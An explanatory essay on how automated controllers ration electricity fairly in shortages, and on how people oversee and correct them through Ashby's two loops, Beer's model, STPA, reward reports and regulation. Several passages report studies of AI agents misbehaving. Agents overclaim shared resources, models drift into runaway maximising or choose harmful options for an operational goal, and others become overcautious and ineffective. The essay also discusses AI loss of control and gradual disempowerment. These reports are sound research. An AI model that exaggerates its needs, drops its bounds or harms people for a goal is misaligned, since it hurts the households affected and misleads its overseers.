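Maximising the worst-served point's share cut the longest blackout from 17 hours to 10. The crew repaired that area's line earlier, but some points in another area lost more power in the evening. The total cost rose by 52% and the demand served fell by 5.8%. Since generation costs fall when customers receive less, the entire increase comes from pricing unserved energy at the value of lost load. Much of the "cost of fairness" therefore depends on the value of lost load, the measure that fairness is meant to correct.

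Mao and colleagues achieved a smaller improvement much more cheaply when they limited the extra cost to 25%. The fairer plan then cost only 8.6% more than the baseline. By their figures, it gave the worst-served point the equivalent of about 10 hours of full supply a day, compared with 7 under the baseline and 14 under the plan that cost 52% more.

Giving more weight to badly served points did not always increase the total loss of service. Setting α at 2 raised the loss by 88%, while considering only the worst-served point raised it by 52%. The formula measures service as a share of each point's own demand, so a hamlet counts as much as a factory, but the total loss is measured in megawatt-hours. When every point had the same demand, the total loss never fell as α rose.

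Mao and colleagues then gave each point a vulnerability score from 1 to 5 and minimised the largest value of

score × hours of supply lost

while guaranteeing each point a fraction of what the fairer plan had given it. In some cases this needed no change to the repairs. Points with a score of 1 took larger cuts in the evening so that a point with a score of 5 stayed on. With no cost limit, guaranteeing 75% achieved both the best possible worst-served point and the best possible vulnerability result.

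When extra cost was limited, guaranteeing everyone a near-equal share conflicted with giving extra help to the people who needed it most. With the guarantee, the largest weighted loss stayed at 70, equivalent to 14 hours for a point with a score of 5, whether the cost limit was 25%, 40% or 50%. Without the guarantee, it fell to 65, 60 and 45 respectively. The scores were random numbers and the results come from one small network, so the percentages should not guide a real utility, but the same conflict could arise anywhere that money is limited.

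A second study found that dividing work more fairly among repair crews also reduced the total unserved load. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya, 2026) simulated five crews on three linked networks of 69 points each. The usual method assigns each failure to the nearest depot. The paper's method instead sets the boundaries between crews' areas so that each crew can expect the same number of failures. The busiest crew's failures fell from 116 to 95, and the unserved load after 30 days was about 2% instead of 12%. The longest wait fell only slightly, from 4.55 hours to 4.43, while the shortest rose from 3.99 to 4.19.

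These results are compatible because the starting points differed. Mao and colleagues started from the cheapest possible plan, so any change had to raise the cost. The nearest-depot rule was a crude starting point that overworked some crews, so sharing the work evenly was better management. A utility that has never optimised its repairs may be able to make them both fairer and faster. But Dehghani and colleagues define fairness as equal waiting, which gives no priority to anyone who is ill.

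### Keeping several needs within bounds

All of these objectives treat hours without power as the harm. People are harmed by what the loss of power does to them, such as the cold. A homeostatic objective deals with this more directly. It sets a lower and upper bound for each of several needs, much like the limits on Ashby's essential variables, and penalises only departures from them:

cost = Σ wₖ × (distance of need k outside its bounds)²

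Suppose half of the 400 homes are well insulated and cool by 0.2 °C an hour without heating, while the other half are draughty and cool by 1 °C an hour. All start at 20 °C, and the lower bound is 16 °C. If every home loses power for 12 hours, the insulated homes fall to 17.6 °C and the draughty ones to 8 °C. If the insulated homes lose power for 20 hours and the draughty ones for 4, the total is still 4,800 home-hours, but no home falls below 16 °C. This plan ranks below equal cuts under leximin on hours of power, because its worst-off homes have fewer hours of power.

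Bounds also remove the incentive to maximize a single measure. Once every home is warm enough, the system gains nothing by adding heat, and overheating counts as a fault. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal for actions that an AI repeats, which can be beneficial in small numbers and harmful in large ones.

The practical drawbacks are that the controller needs indoor temperatures, or good estimates of them, and that in a severe shortage no plan will keep every need within its bounds. The weights wₖ then determine which needs go outside their bounds.

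A language-model agent may also fail to follow such an objective even when it has all the information. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on very simple control tasks of 100 steps, with ten runs per model. In one task, the agent had to keep a quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The agent earned 1 point for each unit it added and lost 10 points for each unit of deviation whenever the quantity was more than 10 units off target. Both models mostly succeeded at this task.

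With two independent quantities, the models often kept one near its target and drove the other far above its own, sometimes after dozens of sensible steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its additions by five units at a time. By the end, one quantity was 3 units above its target of 100 while the other was 10,978 above. The model was then losing more than 100,000 points a step, so this was not specification gaming, which would have raised its score.

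Another task is closer to dividing electricity between two districts. At each step, the agent had 10 units to share between two goals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits but gave everything to the first goal from the eleventh step on. By the last step, it was gaining about 1 point from the first goal and losing 460 to the imbalance penalty. Explicit advice to balance the goals helped but did not stop the failures.

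Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or reverting to a habit of maximising. They did not report how often each failure occurred, and current models are far more capable than those tested. Two ordinary thermostats would have managed the two-quantity task easily, so the tests are not evidence against homeostatic objectives themselves. They are a reason to put the bounds into a conventional controller, or at least to test an agent over long runs, instead of relying on written instructions.

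*ManagerBench* (2025) tested how language models weigh an operational goal against harm to people. GPT-4o and several Qwen models usually chose the harmful option that achieved the goal. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 usually avoided harm, but were so cautious that they became much less effective. An instruction to balance two aims evidently leaves much of the balance up to the model.

### What the formulas leave open

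Every method that gives some homes priority depends on data about who needs it. If the register of medical homes lists only 15 of the 20, the controller treats the other five as ordinary homes and cuts them off for more than 12 hours. Scores for whole areas can also miss people who need priority, since someone on oxygen may live in an area with few vulnerable people.

False claims can make this worse. If 85 healthy households also get onto the register, 100 homes are exempt and the other 300 lose power for 16 hours each, including the five that the register missed. Checking claims protects those five from longer cuts, but a demanding check may deter people who are ill from registering.

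AI agents that request power on behalf of households could exaggerate their needs too. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports a simulation in which agents shared a limited resource and each stated how much it needed. Copies of GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, overclaimed by an average ratio of 0.64 when nothing capped their requests, even though their instructions were to maximise everyone's total welfare. The ratio was 0.02 with a hidden cap, 0.04 with a price that rose with congestion, and zero with a visible cap and a rule to request only what they needed. The comparison was not planned in advance, but it suggests that the rules for making requests matter at least as much as instructing agents to pursue everyone's welfare.

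Even accurate data would not settle how to compare needs. An oxygen machine's four-hour battery sets a clear limit on how long its user can go without power, but there is no similar measure for deciding how many hours a baby spends in a cold bedroom are as bad as a diabetic's spoiled insulin, or a week's lost income for someone who works from home. National Grid argues that a single value of lost load fails to capture the diversity of customers' needs. Using several values would be an improvement, but somebody would have to rank the needs first.

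The choice of whom to count can also change the schedule. Suppose that 100 of the 400 homes have four people each and the other 300 have one. Cutting power to every home for 12 hours treats all 700 people equally and adds up to 8,400 person-hours without power. Cutting power only to the single-person homes, for 16 hours each, reduces the total to 4,800 person-hours, but then only people who live alone lose power, and many of them may be old. Neither total includes people without their own electricity account, such as residents of an informal settlement who depend on a public tap with an electric pump.

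## Who sets the objective, and how is it corrected?

Every welfare objective contains numbers that somebody chose, such as a 12-hour limit on power cuts or a tenfold weight for homes with medical equipment. Engineers usually write these numbers into the controller, within bounds that managers, regulators and legislators set. Some of the numbers will be wrong, so people need a way to find and change them. The controller's feedback loop holds a controlled variable at its setpoint. In a second, slower loop, people compare what is happening to households with limits they have agreed on, and change the setpoint or the objective when a limit is broken.

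### Ashby's two loops

Ashby described this arrangement in *Design for a Brain* and called it ultrastability. In the first loop, an animal constantly acts on its surroundings and senses the result. The second loop runs through the essential variables and acts only when one of them leaves its limits. It then keeps changing how the animal reacts until the variable returns.

Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to demonstrate the idea. It had four linked units, each with a pivoting magnet. If a magnet swung too far, a switch with 25 positions moved one step and changed how that unit responded to the others. The values at each position came from a table of random numbers. The machine stepped through some of the 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of switch positions until it reached one in which all four magnets settled.

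Random search is tolerable only when failed trials are quick and harmless. Suppose that each of ten essential variables has an even chance of falling within its limits in any trial, and that all ten must do so at once. The search then takes an average of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 trials. For a rule about winter power cuts, each trial lasts a winter. Ashby pointed out that a system adapts far faster if its parts can keep their successes. If the ten variables come within their limits one after another, the search takes only about 20 trials. Regulators can also do better than chance, because they can work out which setting caused the harm.

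Ashby's theory is vague about where the limits come from. An animal's limits for blood pressure and temperature evolved, but someone has to choose how many hours a city may go without heat, and Ashby gives no procedure for doing so. The theory also assumes that a system promptly detects when it has broken a limit, as an animal does through pain.

### When news of harm arrives late

Suppose a controller keeps some battery energy in reserve for homes with medical equipment, and the reserve is 8 megawatt-hours too small. Each month a regulator corrects half of the latest reported shortfall. With hospital data that arrive at once, the shortfall halves every month. With data that are three months old, the rule becomes

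next shortfall = current shortfall − 0.5 × (shortfall three months ago)

The numbers are invented, and a negative shortfall means that the reserve is too large, which leaves less energy for everyone else.

| Month | Shortfall with prompt data (MWh) | Shortfall with data three months old (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.1 | −4 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −10 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 12 |

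With late data, the correction that worked with prompt data makes the problem worse, because the regulator keeps responding to a shortfall that earlier corrections have already removed. By month 15 the reserve is further from what people need than it was at the start. If the regulator corrects only a tenth of the gap each month, the swings disappear, but the reserve is still 3.4 megawatt-hours short after nine months.

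Meanwhile, the first loop keeps running. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 26,000 decisions in three months, and a later correction can't undo a death in the first week. The second loop therefore needs at least one early signal, even a crude one. Hospital data may take months, but a utility can know within minutes that a home has been without power for five hours. People also need the authority to suspend a controller on that signal alone, before anyone has proved harm.

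In practice, second loops can be even slower. Texas was warned about power stations freezing in 2011, but it passed a law requiring operators to protect them against cold only after people died in the 2021 winter storm.

### Beer's viable system model

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, turned ideas like Ashby's into a design for organisations. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), Beer argued that any organisation that lasts must perform five functions. In an electricity company they might look like this:

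1. **Operations:** local networks and power stations do the work, each with its own controllers.
2. **Coordination:** shared schedules stop them from disrupting one another.
3. **Internal control:** managers allocate money and equipment, and send auditors to check what the routine reports leave out.
4. **Intelligence:** planners study the outside world and the future, such as an ageing population or harsher winters.
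5. **Policy:** a board decides what the company is for, and settles conflicts between present efficiency and future needs.

Each local network should also have all five functions, and the company is part of a larger viable system. Beer also wanted an alarm that could bypass the normal hierarchy. He called it an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

Beer tried this in Chile, where Salvador Allende's government hired him in 1971 to help run its nationalised industries. Software checked production figures from factories for unusual changes. The factory received the first warning, and if it did not fix the problem within an agreed time, the warning went up a level. Beer also proposed giving households a dial to signal continuously how content they were. The dials never got beyond prototypes, and the military coup of 1973 ended the project.

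The dial was meant to measure welfare directly and quickly, but a few desperate households would barely have changed the average. A household in a power cut might not have been able to send a signal.

Beer used "viable" to mean able to maintain a separate existence, and a company can do that while its customers freeze. In his model, the fifth function decides the purpose, but the model does not specify who should perform that function or how the public can replace them. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss systems theorist, made a related criticism in 1981 that the model covers how to control an organisation effectively but not whether its purposes are good.

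### Control as setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which makes choosing the goals part of control. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise.

They list four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and later reset goals, must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and must have enough variety in their responses, as in Ashby's law. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole. A utility regulator could fail to meet any of these requirements. A long contract with a supplier might prevent changes to the objective, health data might come late, one ruling a year might be too few for thousands of settings, and the controller might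 pursue a poor proxy.

The account makes it easier to describe who has lost control of what. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to a person or group and to a level. An operator may have full control of grid frequency while a tenant can no longer keep a baby warm. People can also lose control without the AI taking it, if the AI disrupts what they depend on, and systems far less capable than a superintelligence can do this.

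One weakness of the definition is that it leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. A regulator who can't keep power cuts under 12 hours could change the goal to under a week and would then, by definition, be in control again. Tenants who had stopped expecting heat would have lost less control than those who still wanted it.

### From losses to constraints

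Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats safety itself as a control problem. On this view, accidents happen when controllers, human or automatic, fail to enforce limits on a system's behaviour, which they can do even if no component breaks. Leveson's method of hazard analysis, STPA, has four steps. Here they are for an imaginary AI controller that sheds load in a city:

1. **List the losses and hazards.** The losses are death or illness, a collapse of the grid, and damaged equipment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to a loss, such as a home going without power for longer than its occupants can safely bear.
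2. **Draw the control structure.** The regulator sets rules for the utility, the utility configures the controller, and the controller opens and closes switches on each circuit. Information flows back through frequency readings, switch positions, household meters and complaints.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe in each of the four ways in the table below.
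4. **Work out why they might happen.** Causes include wrong readings, lost commands and false assumptions in the controller's model.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The controller sheds nothing while frequency keeps falling | Shed enough load before generators begin to disconnect |
| Given when it should not be | It cuts off a gas compressor or a home with an oxygen machine | Leave listed circuits on unless no others remain |
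| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It reconnects a circuit before there is power to supply it | Reconnect only when spare generation covers the circuit |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It leaves one circuit off for 30 hours | Rotate after four hours if another circuit can take a turn |

The fourth step often reveals problems that reviewing the objective would miss. Suppose the controller orders a circuit back on at 6 p.m., but the switch jams. If the controller is programmed to treat every command as successful, it records the homes as supplied and resets their outage clock to zero. It may then pass over them for hours because they appear to have had their turn. A further constraint should therefore require the controller to check each reconnection against the household meters and alert a repair crew if the meters do not confirm it.

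The constraints can conflict. In a deep shortage the controller may be unable to both shed enough load and rotate every circuit after four hours, so the utility has to rank the constraints in advance. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can't show which hazard deserves the most money. It works from a list of losses that people draw up at the start. If nobody lists illness from cold, the analysis will produce no constraint to prevent it, however carefully the engineers complete the later steps.

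### Keeping a record of the objective

Such an analysis goes out of date as the city and the controller change. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that designers update for as long as a system is in use. It records what the system optimises, why, and what evidence would show that the choice was wrong. They think a one-off description is inadequate because a system that acts on the world also changes it. In Los Gatos, California, for example, routing software sent drivers along a supposed short cut and congested suburban streets, affecting residents who had not been its users.

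A reward report has six sections. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes two of them: "optimization intent", which covers performance measures and ways the system might fail, and "institutional interface", which covers the outside bodies the system deals with and how it stays accountable to them. The other four cover the system's details, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes completing the report before deployment, so that regulators and the public can argue about an objective before it affects anyone.

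For the load-shedding controller, a utility could proceed as follows:

1. Before the first winter, write down the objective, its weights, the alternatives considered and who approved them.
2. State what would count as failure, for example more than ten homes exceeding the four-hour limit in a month.
3. Name the groups affected, including people who don't hold an account, and how each can object.
4. After each shortage, add the results and any complaints.
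5. If a failure condition is met, record the new weight or limit, the reason for it and the date of the next review.

The second step matters most because it makes the utility commit to a test before knowing the result. But filing a report doesn't change the controller, and a company could file vague reports for years. A regulator therefore has to be able to reject vague reports and to order changes to the controller when a failure condition is met. Outside testers can also check whether the controller pursues the objective stated in the report.

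### Institutions that need people less

All of these methods assume that some institution wants to correct the objective. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Workers could strike, and a government that ruined its citizens lost tax revenue. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions lose a reason to treat people well, and competition may push them to favour arrangements that don't need people. This can happen without any AI seizing power. The process ends with humans "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted by Chin and colleagues).

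Suppose a utility earns 70% of its revenue from households. If poor service drives away a tenth of that business, revenue falls by 7%. If data centres later become its main customers and households provide only 20% of revenue, the same poor service reduces revenue by only 2%. Staff matter too, because a control-room engineer can refuse an order to cut off a hospital ward, while an automated controller will refuse only if somebody designed it to.

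This argument has several good replies. Most households can't switch to another electricity network, so their protection already comes mainly from law rather than from their value as customers. In many democracies, pensioners and disabled people do little paid work but keep substantial public support because they vote and because others care about them. AI could also help ordinary people read and contest a utility's filings. If AI systems faithfully served their users, those users might notice the drift and use the systems to stop it.

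Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes and laws can more easily lose their effect once governments no longer need their citizens, and that the economy, the state and culture influence each other, so a loss of human influence in one can weaken people's protection in another. Nobody has seen this process happen in full, and the argument is stronger as a reason to watch for a gradual loss of influence than as a forecast. The researchers' proposals include measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening that of humans. For a utility, one simple measure would be how often household complaints lead to a change in the controller's settings.

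### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) says that a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

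None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in effect since 27 July 2026 postponed them for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The category is also narrower than it sounds. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls it a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. A recital in the original Act describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Read literally, it would cover a monitor that warns of dangerous water pressure but might leave out the AI that runs the pumps. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) offer a non-binding interpretation, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

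The EU AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, and the risks covered include those to health. These requirements go beyond reliability, but they do not oblige anyone to measure how households are faring. The closest the Act comes to a welfare assessment is requiring some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, but Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure from this requirement.

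The Act could supply one fairly quick signal for the second loop. Providers of high-risk systems must report a death linked to the system within ten days of learning about it. But somebody has to suspect the link first, and in Texas the official count missed many deaths.

### North American standards

In the United States and much of Canada, NERC's mandatory standards cover the reliability of the main grid. Guidance on AI has mostly tried to fit it into these rules. The Texas Reliability Entity enforces the standards in Texas. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for the entity from March 2026, Dziho (2026) rates AI a moderate risk and calls it a tool, "not a replacement for engineers or operators". Dziho recommends good data, explainable models, security and human review.

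Human review has limits. In one of Dziho's own demonstrations, a program that predicts which points on a network are at risk of voltage problems was right 84% of the time but missed 5 of the 21 points at risk. An engineer who reviewed only its warnings would not have looked at those five.

The standards concern the grid. For example, NERC's rule on emergency operations requires operators to plan load shedding so that it spares critical loads, but "critical" here means essential to the grid's reliability, as with gas facilities that feed power stations. A dialysis clinic doesn't qualify, and the rule leaves protecting it to states and utilities.

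State regulators track power cuts, usually as the average number of minutes without power per customer, and many exclude days with major storms. The average doesn't show how a utility divided the cuts among its customers, and deaths often occur on the excluded days.

### Audits of utilities

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission voted to make utilities report twice a year on their use of AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Utilities must explain what they use AI for and what type of model they use. Officials raised concerns about privacy and fabricated output, while the commission's chairman said the technology had already brought some benefits. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the regulators also see a new risk to critical infrastructure.

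The first filings were due in mid-November, 60 days after the vote. They are inventories of models and uses, which regulators need before they can check anything else, but they do not cover what each system optimises or who loses when it errs. The commission could ask for both in something like a reward report.

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. This view is not the result of an audit, but if it is right, a regulator who learned of a harmful power cut months later would have no record to help trace the cause.

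Some older rules that don't mention AI come closer to measuring welfare. British network companies must compensate households whose power is off for more than a set time, normally 12 hours but longer after severe storms. The rule counts each home separately, so a good average doesn't excuse a long power cut, and it applies whether a person or an AI made the switching decisions. But households are compensated only after the power cut, and the amount is the same for a healthy adult as for someone on oxygen.
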